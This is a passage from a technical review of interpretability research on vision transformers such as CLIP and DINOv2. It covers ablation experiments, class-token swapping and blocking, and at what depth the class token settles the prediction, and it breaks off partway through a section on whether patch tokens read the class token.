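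The decomposition is exact only for the unaltered run. If a term changes, a real normalization step would compute a new mean and variance, but the decomposition keeps the old ones. The effect is probably small, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector, so a wrong scale matters only by giving $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ too much or too little weight relative to the other terms. The normalization at the start of each layer doesn't cause this problem for the layer terms, because those terms are the layers' outputs.

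### Replacing the MLP and attention terms

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each term's value for an individual image with its mean over the ImageNet validation set, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the same set. In one experiment they replaced all the MLP terms at once. In another they replaced the part of every attention term that comes from the class token attending to itself, first alone and then together with the MLP terms.

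| OpenCLIP model | Intact | MLP terms at their mean | Class token's own contribution at its mean | Both at their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Mean-ablating the MLPs' direct contribution lowers accuracy by 3.18 pp in the smallest model and by 1.13 and 1.65 pp in the larger ones. Mean-ablation keeps the constant part of each term, so the MLP terms may still be large. The small drop shows only that their variation from image to image adds little to the final sum. Ablating the class token's own contribution lowers accuracy by about 1 pp. In ViT-B/16, accuracy was slightly higher with both replaced than with only the MLP terms replaced, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight here.

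Starting from the first attention layer, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the terms of one more layer at each step. Accuracy stayed almost level until only the last four attention layers were left intact, then fell steeply. Four layers are a third of ViT-B's depth, a sixth of ViT-L's and an eighth of ViT-H's, so the layers that write directly into the class token make up a smaller share of the larger models.

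Gandelsman and colleagues also combined the replacements in ViT-L. They set all the MLP terms and the first 20 attention layers to their means, and restricted the output of each of the 64 remaining heads to a subspace of at most 60 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 72.77%, within 2.5 percentage points of the intact model. The image-specific output of those 64 heads, even when reduced, is therefore nearly enough for the model's usual accuracy.

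Replacing the direct terms from the first layer upwards tests whether the late terms are sufficient, but doesn't quite test whether they are necessary, because the early terms have already been replaced by the time the late ones are. The curve would look the same if early and late layers had written the same content into the class token. Starting from the last layer can show whether they did. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) ran this experiment on a CLIP ViT-B/16 in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, and accuracy fell quickly to zero once they had replaced the last few layers. The early layers' direct terms therefore hold no spare copy of the content, and for CLIP the late layers are both sufficient and necessary as direct writers.

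### How early layers act through late ones

None of this makes the early layers or the MLPs dispensable. A head in layer $\ell$ writes into the class token a weighted sum of transformed token states, and each of those states is a running total of earlier work:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}^{i} = \mathbf{z}_0^{i} + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell-1}\left([\text{MSA}^m]_i + [\text{MLP}^m]_i\right)$$

Suppose the MLP in layer 6 recognizes fur at a certain patch and adds a vector for it to that patch token, and a head in layer 11 later moves the vector to the class token. The decomposition attributes the whole contribution to layer 11. Setting layer 6's direct term to its mean changes only what that MLP wrote into the class token. The patch tokens stay the same, so the fur vector still reaches the class token through layer 11. Deleting layer 6 from the running model would remove the vector before the head could move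 it.

The same three researchers later measured part of this route. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed individual MLP neurons. A neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ has an activation $p_i^{\ell,n}$ at each token $i$, and it adds that multiple of a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}^{\ell,n}$ to the token's state. Its second-order effect is everything that later attention heads carry from there into the class token:

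$$\phi_n^\ell(x) = \sum_{\ell'=\ell+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i^{\ell,n}\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\;\mathbf{P}\,W_{VO}^{\ell',h}\,\mathbf{w}^{\ell,n}$$

The first two factors in each term, the neuron's activation at a token and the class token's attention to that token in a later head, depend on the image. The rest of the term is a fixed direction in the text space.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. One layer at a time, they replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons with their means over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Zero-shot accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10 (counting from zero), just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, 9 to 11. Replacing the effects in layer 9 left accuracy at 29.6%. These neurons have almost no direct effect, but much of the model's accuracy depends on their effects through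 the next few attention layers.

Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced the same neurons' activations with their means in the running model and let all later layers recompute. This measures the total effect, and accuracy was much higher, at 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair by later layers. The lower figure comes from subtracting one kind of path from the final sum while keeping everything that later layers computed using the neurons' output, so it should not be read as the accuracy of a CLIP model without these neurons. Together, the two results suggest that the neurons normally supply much of what the class token receives, and that the network can make up part of the loss when they are ablated.

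Any single neuron matters for very few images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing a neuron's second-order effect with its mean did not significantly change accuracy if they excluded the images where the effect was largest, fewer than 2% of the total. Replacing it on only the 100 images where it was largest significantly reduced accuracy. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop for a single layer was smaller than in the small model and the effect was spread over more layers, so the concentration just below the last attention layers is partly specific to the small model.

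Second-order effects cover only one kind of indirect path. They omit a neuron's influence on other neurons and on queries and keys, which determine where later heads attend. They also omit longer chains, in which one patch token takes in content from another before a late head attends to it. Layers 0 to 7 probably act largely through such chains, since neither their direct nor second-order effects are large.

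### Removing the heads that carry a background cue

The attention terms divide further. Each layer's term is a sum over heads and tokens, and projecting the parts separately gives one vector in the text space for every combination:

$$c_{i,\ell,h} = \mathbf{P}\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\,\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}^{i}$$

Summing these over the tokens $i$ gives one head's contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to test whether particular heads carry a particular kind of content. For each late head, they searched a pool of 3,498 short descriptions for those whose text directions accounted for most of the variation in the head's output. They then judged the head's role from the resulting list. For example, the list for one head in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L began with "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", and they labelled the head "locations".

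Such labels are only interpretations of a list, so Gandelsman and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify a bird when the background doesn't match its type. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. They replaced the direct contribution of each head they had labelled as geographic or scenic location with its mean. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

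| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The most often cited result is the 25.2 pp gain in ViT-L, but in the control, a lucky choice of random heads gained 10 pp in the same model. ViT-H improved by only 6.1 pp, and its accuracy on its worst group, waterbirds on land, was still below the 50% expected by chance.

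Accuracy within each group shows the effect of removing the heads more clearly. If the heads carry background information, removing them should shrink the gap in accuracy between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5% | 63.5 → 81.6% | 45.6 → 57.5% | 96.1 → 94.3% |
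| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1% | 66.2 → 77.8% | 47.7 → 72.9% | 94.8 → 94.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3% | 37.2 → 43.3% | 71.0 → 87.9% | 96.4 → 98.0% |

The gap shrank for both kinds of bird in all three models. For landbirds, it fell from 47.1 to 22.0 percentage points in ViT-L and from 25.4 to 10.1 in ViT-H. ViT-H's worst group therefore seems to have improved only slightly more because the removal left a general bias towards "landbird" in place than because it missed the right heads. The remaining 22-point gap in ViT-L means that other parts of the model also carry background information.

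The replacement value could affect these figures. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the procedure as mean-ablation in their main text but as zeroing in an appendix. Zeroing a head's direct contribution also removes its constant part, and with only two categories, removing a constant vector can shift the predictions for many images towards one of them.

Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment but chose the heads and MLPs automatically. They scored each component by how closely its contribution followed the whole representation along directions for a feature such as location. They then picked the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds, and replaced their contributions with their means. They also rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that contained birds. In their CLIP ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%. Accuracy fell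 when bird and background matched, from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. These drops are strong evidence that the removed components carried a background cue that had helped the model in those cases.

### Where in the image the contributions come from

Adding the terms $c_{i,\ell,h}$ over layers and heads instead gives the contribution of each token position. Since the class token's own share is worth only about 1 pp, nearly all the useful content in the final sum comes from the patch positions. Gandelsman and colleagues mapped how far each position pushed the image representation towards the text for the correct category, and compared the map with hand-drawn object outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images. After thresholding, the contribution map assigned 75.21% of pixels correctly to object or background, against 65.67% for a map of the raw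 attention weights. Unlike raw attention weights, the contribution map takes account of the value vectors and is specific to one category.

The sum attributes to position $i$ everything its token holds in the late layers, including content from elsewhere in the image. OpenCLIP's high-norm artifact tokens may hold a lot of this non-local content. The better match with object outlines suggests that much of the content is local, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would change without those patches.

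### Suppressing heads in the running model

The Waterbirds experiments edit the final sum and leave the computation that produced it untouched. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, altered heads inside the running model, so that every later layer received the altered states. In a chosen head they multiplied all attention weights on patch tokens by $\beta = 0.1$ and rescaled the weights to sum to one. (This $\beta$ is a single number, unrelated to the vector in layer normalization.) If the class token's weight was $a_0$, it becomes

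$$a_0' = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + \beta\,(1 - a_0)}$$

A weight of 0.2 on the class token rises to 0.71. The change applies to every token's attention, so the head now sends mostly class-token content to the patches as well. A change in performance may therefore come from the extra class-token content as well as from the missing patch content.

Lin and colleagues suppressed the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP ViT-B one at a time and measured how well the model found the right image for a caption. Their score, mean recall, is the average of the shares of captions whose image is among the top one, five and ten results. The intact model scored 79.9. For most heads in the first six layers, suppression changed the score by 0.3 points or less, but suppressing head 11 of layer 3 (counting from zero) lowered it to 77.2. The largest drop from suppressing any one head was 3.7 points. A head in the fourth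 of twelve layers can therefore matter almost as much as any other, and ranking heads by their direct effects would miss this. These are total effects in a different CLIP model, so they are only loosely comparable with the OpenCLIP results.

Other heads lowered the score, and suppressing head 6 of the last layer raised it to 81.1. Lin and colleagues then searched for the best set of heads to suppress, either with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate sets, or by learning a suppression factor for each head. For ImageNet, they chose the heads using 500 image-text pairs from its training set. Suppressing the heads chosen by the genetic algorithm raised zero-shot accuracy in all three sizes of OpenCLIP, from 68.12% to 69.17% in ViT-B, from 72.62% to 74.11% in ViT-L and from 76.17% to 77.28% in ViT-H.

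A search of this kind on English CLIP models suppressed 31% of heads in ViT-B, 34% in ViT-L and 40% in ViT-H, with more in the shallow and deep layers than in the middle. Suppressing deep heads can help even though direct effects are concentrated there, because a head with a large direct effect can still push the representation the wrong way for a given task. The choice of heads was also specific to the data. On a set of retrieval tasks with pictures of code, formulas and Chinese text, suppression lowered the average score from 17.1% to 14.6%. Because the search kept whatever raised the score, the gains are evidence that the full set of heads is not the best one for the tasks where scores rose, but they give little evidence about what any suppressed head does.

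### CLIP models built on convolutional networks

OpenAI also released CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a network of convolutional layers. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, point out that the sum over layers doesn't hold for these models. A ResNet has residual connections too, but after each addition it applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so an early layer's output doesn't pass unchanged to the end.

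These models have a class token all the same. After the last convolution, a single attention layer reads the image features, and the class token that collects them starts as the average of the image tokens. Unlike a ViT's class token, it thus holds image content before any attention takes place. With only one attention layer, the question of depth has a trivial answer, but the layer's output still splits into parts. If $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_n^h$ is the direction in which head $h$ sends that neuron's signal, then

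$$M(x) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^h\, z_{i,n}\, \mathbf{w}_n^h$$

Summing over positions gives one contribution for each neuron-head pair. Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions over 1,000 ImageNet images and mean-ablated the lowest 80%. This reduced ImageNet accuracy by only about 5%. The remaining pairs were the same for every image, so a fixed minority of pairs supplies most of what the class token gains.

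The pairs are also simpler than whole neurons. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with its mean plus a multiple of one fixed direction, accuracy stayed at the original 70.7%. Doing the same to whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%, and even with four directions per neuron it reached only 70.0%. Different heads evidently send the same neuron's signal in different directions, so a neuron's total contribution mixes several kinds of content.

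### Does the late concentration hold outside CLIP?

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer sum to other vision transformers. Their program works backwards from the final representation through the recorded computation, splitting each linear step into its parts and stopping at nonlinear ones. They applied it to six models. CLIP ViT-B/16, DeiT, the original DINO and DINOv2 have a plain ViT design with a class token, while Swin and MaxViT use more elaborate forms of attention and have no class token. In each model, they replaced the layers' direct contributions with their means one after another, starting with the last layer, and tracked ImageNet accuracy.

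In DINOv2, as in CLIP, accuracy dropped quickly to zero once the last few layers were replaced. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced. Replacing MaxViT's last four layers had little effect on accuracy. The first few layers contributed little directly in any of the six models.

The earliest layers have a weak direct effect in every model tested, but the effect is sharply concentrated in the last few layers only in CLIP and DINOv2. In DeiT and DINO, the middle layers already write enough into the class token to classify many images without the last layers. Self-repair cannot explain this, because no layer could respond to the change.

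Balasubramanian and colleagues link the difference to training data. DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT were trained on ImageNet, while CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much larger collections. They suggest that training on ImageNet leads a model to store features useful for ImageNet categories redundantly across layers. The training objective alone doesn't explain the difference, since DINO used no labels and yet behaved like the supervised models. But only CLIP and DINOv2 represent the larger collections, and their training recipes also differ from those of the other models. Training one architecture with one objective on both kinds of data would show whether the data is responsible.

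## At what depth does the class token come to determine the prediction?

CLIP's last four attention layers write most of the image content directly into the class token, but these direct effects don't establish the depth at which the prediction is settled. That depends on whether later layers can still change the prediction, given what the class token already holds. The most direct test is to swap class tokens between images after each layer, but few such sweeps appear to have been published for vision transformers. The available evidence consists of one blocking experiment, a set of models trained with the class token inserted at a late layer, and weaker measurements on unmodified models. Most of it points to the last few layers, often the last one or two. The giant DINOv2 model is the main exception.

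### Swapping the class token between images

This test is activation patching of a single token, repeated at every depth. The experimenter copies the class token of a dog photograph after layer $\ell$ into the run on a cat photograph and leaves the cat's patch tokens in place. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything after layer $\ell$, including the classifier, and $\mathbf{Z}_\ell$ for all the patch tokens, the output is

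$$F_\ell\big(\mathbf{z}_\ell^{cls}(\text{dog}),\ \mathbf{Z}_\ell(\text{cat})\big)$$

Repeating this for every layer and for many pairs of images gives two curves. One shows how often the model predicts the donor's category (here "dog"), and the other how often it predicts the recipient's ("cat").

The architecture guarantees that a swap before the first layer leaves the prediction at "cat" and that a swap after the last layer changes it to "dog". The experiment therefore measures the depth at which the donor's curve rises above the recipient's. If the curves cross after layer 6 of 12, the class token already holds enough information by then to outweigh everything the last six layers take from the cat's patches. If they cross only after layer 11, the patches can still reverse the prediction until very late in the network.

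The crossover marks the point where the accumulated evidence passes half of the total, which need not be the layer that adds the most. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a 12-layer model gives the right category a lead of 10 points over the other one, and that layers 9, 10, 11 and 12 contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 of those points. A swap after layer 10 brings in 3 points for "dog", and the last two layers then add 7 points for "cat", so "cat" wins. A swap after layer 11 brings in 6 points for "dog" against 4 for "cat", so "dog" wins. The crossover therefore comes after layer 11, although layer 12 contributes the most.

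If contributions added up like this, the direct effects alone would predict the crossover, but in a trained model the class token's state also determines its queries, and so where later heads attend. A class token from a dog photograph may take in less from the cat's patches than the cat's own class token would. The patches can also attend to the swapped-in class token and change as a result. The swap's advantage over adding up direct terms is that it includes these effects.

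The shares of predictions that match the donor's and recipient's categories need not add up to 100%, because the model can predict a third category from the mixed state. A useful control takes the donor from the recipient's own category. If accuracy also falls with this control, the mixture itself is harming the model's predictions.

In a model with registers, the experimenter must choose whether to copy them too. If only the class token is copied, it can still collect information about the cat from the registers, so the crossover may come later than if both are copied. For DINOv2, the swap also needs a linear probe trained beforehand on unmodified class tokens.

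### Blocking access to the patches in a range of layers

The companion test leaves every state in place but stops the class token from attending to the patches in some of the layers. Here too, the result at one extreme is known in advance, because blocking this attention in every layer makes the output the same for every image. Blocking it only in the early layers tests whether the class token can still collect enough information for the prediction in the late ones, and blocking it only in the late layers tests whether the class token already had enough by then.

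Blocking late layers is a less demanding test of the class token than a swap, because it introduces no competing evidence. In the example above, blocking layers 11 and 12 leaves the right category ahead by 3 points, so the prediction stays correct. After a swap at the same depth, 7 points of evidence from the other image's patches outweigh that lead. The class token's state can therefore be sufficient for the right answer at a depth where another image's patches can still change the prediction.

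In models without registers, blocking all the patches means the class token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1 and returns its own value. Such an input may never have occurred during training. Removing the attention output altogether, or replacing it with its average over a dataset, would show how much this matters.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, removed the class token from the first 11 of the 12 layers in a supervised ViT-B/16, so the patches attended only to one another. They then inserted a class token before layer 12 and let it exchange information with the patches once. They produced the inserted token's state by running the model on the class token alone, so it was the same for every image.

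The altered model classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% for the intact model. Its top five predictions included the correct category for 94.18% of the images, compared with 97.16% for the intact model. A single layer of attention can therefore collect most of the information needed for the prediction, provided that the patches have already gone through 11 layers. Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that the class token gathers global information mostly in the last layer instead of building it up throughout the network.

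The experiment supports the claim that the last layer is nearly sufficient, but it doesn't establish the claim about the intact model. The class token might normally collect the category in layers 8 to 11 and again in layer 12. Cutting off the earlier layers would then do little harm, because layer 12 supplies the same content. Such redundancy is plausible in supervised models, since accuracy fell only gradually when Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of DeiT's layers, starting from the last. To test for redundancy in this ViT-B/16, one would have to block layer 12 alone and check whether the class token's state after layer 11 gives the right answer.

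The cause of the 5.59 pp loss is also hard to identify. The class token could be missing content it normally collects before layer 12, the patches could be missing information they normally get from the class token, or the inserted vector could be disruptive because it is unfamiliar.

Ghiasi and colleagues found further evidence of late mixing in the patch tokens. They applied the classifier, which was trained only on the class token, to each final patch token in turn. It classified 75.75% of images correctly on average across positions, and 80.16% at the best position. They compare the last layer to average pooling because it seems to give every token roughly the same information about the whole image. But the patch tokens had also passed through all the earlier layers, so these figures don't isolate what the last layer added.

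### Models trained with a late class token

Researchers can also make the change before training and let the model adapt to it. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) argued that a standard ViT uses the same weights both to guide attention among the patches and to summarize the patches for the classifier, and that these two jobs conflict. To test this, they trained versions of DeiT-Small, a 12-layer supervised ViT, that differed only in the layer at which the class token joined the sequence.

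| Class token enters after layer | Layers it passes through | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 12 | 79.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 80.5% |
| 11 | 1 | 80.3% |
| No class token, patches averaged | – | 80.3% |

All seven models have about 22 million parameters and need the same compute to run. A class token that goes through only the last two layers does at least as well as one present from the start. Touvron and colleagues suggest that leaving the class token out of the first ten layers avoids disturbing the attention among patches. They think it still needs two layers to compile the patch information, because a single layer comes close to taking a weighted average. The differences in accuracy are too small to settle these details. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.2 pp, and accuracy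 also varies between training runs of the same model. It is safer to conclude that access to the patches in the first ten layers brings no measurable benefit.

Inserting the class token after layer 11 gives nearly the same arrangement as in the experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues. Imposing this arrangement on a finished model lowered accuracy by 5.59 pp, whereas training a model with it did not lower accuracy. The two models differ in size and training, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the loss in the finished model came from disrupting a computation that had adapted to an early class token. It also limits what the late-insertion models can show about ordinary ViTs, which may come to rely on an early class token even though a network trained without one can manage without it.

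Touvron and colleagues then separated patch processing from class-token updates in a design called CaiT (Class-Attention in Image Transformers). The patches first go through ordinary layers with no class token. In a final stage, the patches stay fixed and only the class token changes, by attending to them and to itself. With 12 layers in total, accuracy was 80.6% with 11 patch layers and 1 class layer, 80.3% with 10 and 2, and 79.6% with 9 and 3. A layer therefore seems to help more when it processes patches than when it updates the class token. Adding two class layers to 12 patch layers gave 80.8%, with 26 million parameters instead of 22 million, and a third class layer did not improve accuracy further. In a model with 36 patch layers, the class-attention stage raised accuracy from 83.0% to 83.2%.

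Late insertion also makes attention maps more complete. CaiT's class token attends to the patches in only two layers, so two sets of maps show all of its attention to them. In a small CaiT model, Touvron and colleagues observed that the class token attended mainly to the object in the first of these layers and to the wider scene in the second.

More recent work has returned to the conflict between the two jobs. Marouani and colleagues found that class and patch tokens share fewer active coordinates as depth increases. They give the two kinds of token separate layers for part of the processing but keep the attention that connects them, so the class token can specialize without being added late in the network. Lappe and Giese argue for a more radical change, with neither registers nor a class token in the hidden layers, so that attention maps show where the global representation comes from.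 This design would be close to CaiT's, with an added constraint to stop patches from storing global information.

### What the class token holds at each layer

Other studies follow the class token through a model without intervening. This makes them weaker evidence about what determines the prediction, but they cover more kinds of model.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the final classifier's weights to the tokens at every layer of supervised ViTs. They scored each token by how high the correct category ranked:

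$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of categories ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of categories}}$$

A score of 1 means that the correct category comes first, and random rankings average about 0.5. With 1,000 categories, a token still scores 0.95 when 50 wrong categories rank above the correct one. On five images from each category of ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines, the class token's average score rose with depth in every model that had a class token. The patch tokens' scores rose too, but varied more from token to token.

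To find which step shaped the running prediction, Vilas and colleagues compared the top category of each token's state after a layer with the top category of the attention step's output and of the MLP step's output. In early layers the state usually matched neither, so its top category came from combining several sources. The state matched the attention output most often in the last layer. It matched the MLP output most often in layer 11 of the 12-layer models, and somewhat nearer the end in ViT-L/16.

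Vilas and colleagues attribute the order to the architecture. The class token last reads from the patches in the final attention step, so the last MLP that can affect it through the patches is the one in the second-to-last layer. A model that averages its patch tokens doesn't have this limit, and in such a model the MLP's influence peaked in the last layer. The finding fits the blocking result for ViT-B/16, in which the patches were ready for the class token to collect from after 11 layers. But the match rates cover all tokens together, and agreement between two top categories doesn't establish that one caused the other.

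*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict ImageNet categories at every layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. At each layer, one probe used the class token and another used the average of the patch tokens, excluding those that draw unusually large amounts of attention. The class token gave lower accuracy than the patch average in the middle layers and overtook it only in the final layers, so the category was easier to recover from the patches for most of the network's depth. The comparison favours the patches to some extent, because averaging over a whole image cancels much of the noise in single tokens. The result still agrees with the finding that CLIP's late attention layers make most of the direct contribution to its output.

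Parodi and colleagues trained probes on the class token at successive layers of three small self-supervised models, DINOv2 with and without registers and DINOv3. Classification emerged only in the last two of the 12 layers. In the DINOv2 model without registers, the class token mostly attended to itself in the early layers, so it would have taken in little information from other tokens. The patches' usefulness for matching the same point across two views of an image peaked earlier, around the seventh to ninth layer, and then declined, except in DINOv3.

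These curves come from one training run per probe, and the main probes had only about 40 training images per category. A probe trained on so few images can miss information that could be detected with more, so near-zero accuracy in the sixth layer is weak evidence that the class token holds no information about the category there.

### Why the measurements can point to different layers

Suppose that an MLP in layer 5 detects stripes at a few patches. A head in layer 9 copies the stripe signal to the class token, in a direction that the final classifier ignores. In layer 11, an MLP converts the signal into a direction that raises the score for "zebra". If nothing else in the model bears on zebras, the available methods give these results:

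| Measurement | Layer it points to |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the class token | 9 |
| Final classifier applied to the class token | 11 |
| Direct effect on the score | 11 |
| Total effect of disabling a layer's contribution | 5, 9 and 11 |
| Blocking the class token's access to patches | 9 |
| Swapping the class token between images | 9 |

All of these results are correct. A probe can use any direction, so it succeeds as soon as the stripe signal arrives in the class token. The signal appears in the direct effect, and in a readout with the final classifier's own weights, only after layer 11 converts it. The total effect also includes the detector in layer 5. A swap after layer 9 carries the zebra's signal into another image's run, where layer 11 still converts it.

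Redundancy makes the measurements differ even more. If another head copies the same signal in layer 10, disabling either head alone doesn't change the prediction, although a probe still detects the signal from layer 9 onwards.

A probe can also detect information that the rest of the model never uses. Vilas and colleagues tested this on patch tokens in ViT-B/32. They trained a classifier for every token position and layer, with ten examples per category, and ranked the tokens by how well the classifiers recovered the correct category. In some inner layers, these probes identified the category more accurately than the model's own classifier weights. But when they removed tokens in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens affected the model's decision. The probe curves for CLIP and DINO therefore call for caution. A rise in the last layers shows where the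 category becomes easy to decode, but the prediction may depend on earlier states that a probe can't decode.

Applying the final classifier's weights to early layers can produce the opposite error. Low scores there may only mean that the network stores the category in a different form until the end. The swap avoids both problems because the model's own later layers use the state.

### What changes with model size

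Lappe and Giese used cosine similarity to compare the class token's state at each layer with its final state in four DINOv2 models without registers. In the small, base and large models, the similarity stayed low until it jumped at the last layer. In the giant model, which has 40 layers, it rose smoothly, and the state after the second-to-last layer was already very close to the final one.

The cause they propose is the skip connection, the step that adds a token's old state back in after attention. Leaving out the output projection, the class token after the last attention step is

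$$\mathbf{z}'^{\,cls}_{L} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i\mathbf{v}_i \;+\; a_{cls}\mathbf{v}_{cls} \;+\; \mathbf{z}_{L-1}^{cls}$$

Training determines the size of the last term relative to the rest. Lappe and Giese measured the lengths of the patch term and the skip term on photographs from the MS COCO dataset. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the skip term dominated in the giant one. A last-layer attention map of the giant model therefore describes only a small correction to a nearly finished representation.

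Vector length and cosine similarity don't reliably show what distinguishes one image from another. A few coordinates that are huge and nearly the same for every image can dominate both measures yet contribute nothing to the prediction. Lappe and Giese found this pattern in the giant model's registers, and it could affect the class token too.

They also used a measure that removes anything shared by all images, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be the normal class-token output for one image, and each row of $Y$ the output computed from a single source, either the patch term or the skip term. After subtracting the mean of each column,

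$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the similarity of every pair of images, so CKA is high if the normal output and the output from the patches alone agree on which images are alike. In the larger models, they agreed poorly, and results on ImageNet matched those on COCO. This intervention on the last layer supports the view that the giant model's class token has gathered most of its content earlier. CKA compares how the outputs arrange images and doesn't measure accuracy, so it would also be useful to replace one image's class token with another's before the last layer. The giant model should then usually predict the category of the image that supplied the token, while in the small model the patches of the image that received it could still prevent this.

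Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have more capacity than the training task requires, so they can solve it before the last layer. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation, since the large model has twice as many layers as the base model and its class token still changes sharply at the end. The training procedure could also account for the contrast, because Oquab and colleagues trained the giant model directly and then distilled the three smaller ones from it.

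Other model families don't show the same shift. In CLIP, the direct writing stays within the last four attention layers at every size tested. In the supervised ViT-L/16, the influence of attention on the running prediction still peaks in the last layer. Early settling has so far been found in only one DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters and is larger than any of the CLIP or supervised models in these comparisons.

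## Do patch tokens need to read the class token?

Patch tokens can also attend to the class token in every layer, and some researchers infer from attention maps that this gives patches information about the rest of the image. In a supervised ViT, blocking this attention did not reduce the share of patches from which the correct category could be identified. In a small DINOv2 model without registers, zeroing the class token cut segmentation performance by more than half, but the zero vector itself may have caused much of that loss. Models trained without attention from patches to the class token lose little performance.

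### The relay claim

Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) state the claim most explicitly in *FlowCut*. They wanted to discard redundant image tokens in vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model. To decide which tokens to discard, they recorded for each encoder token which token it attended to most and which token attended to it most.

In early layers, patches attended mainly to their neighbours and the class token, while the class token spread its attention widely. In deep layers, the patches all attended to the same few distant tokens, and the class token's attention gradually converged on them too. Tong and colleagues call the class token a "global information relay". They reasoned that a patch has little direct access to distant patches early on, so the class token must have supplied the information that later directs the patch's attention to them.

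A relay needs two steps. The class token takes in content from patch $j$ in one layer, and patch $i$ takes it from the class token in the next. For one head in each layer, and leaving out normalization and the MLP, the content that arrives is

$$\alpha_{i,cls}^{\ell+1}\;\alpha_{cls,j}^{\ell}\;W_{VO}^{\ell+1}\,W_{VO}^{\ell}\;\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}^{j}$$

The weight a distant patch gets through the class token is the product of two attention weights, so it can be very small. Suppose patch $i$ gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to itself and 15 neighbours combined, and the last 0.2 evenly to the 180 other patches. If the class token spreads its own attention evenly over all 196 patches, each distant patch reaches patch $i$ through the class token with a weight of 0.2/196, or about 0.001. Its direct weight is 0.2/180, which is also about 0.001. Recording only patch $i$'s strongest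 connection would show the class token or a neighbour and miss the direct connections to distant patches, even though they carry as much weight as the route through the class token.

The relay is also coarse because the class token has a single value vector within each head, so every patch receives the same content and only the amount varies. In the first layer, that content is the same for every image. In CLIP ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues recovered the category more easily from the patches than from the class token until the final layers, so for most of the network's depth the class token had no better summary to pass back.

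Patches and the class token may also converge on a few tokens for other reasons. Content can spread from neighbour to neighbour over several layers, and a token whose key matches almost any query will attract attention from both patches and the class token even if they exchange no information. The pruning method's success doesn't establish that the class token relays information to patches. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.0% of its average performance with 88.9% of the image tokens removed, which shows that the scores picked out useful tokens. However, the method uses the average of all tokens for encoders that have no class token, so useful scores do not require such a relay.

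### Cutting the patches off in a supervised ViT

Vilas and colleagues intervened in ViT-B/32 to test whether patch tokens depend on attention to the class token. They applied the model's own classifier to each patch token after the last layer and measured the class identifiability rate, which is the share of patches for which the correct category ranked first. The rate was 60.73% in the intact model.

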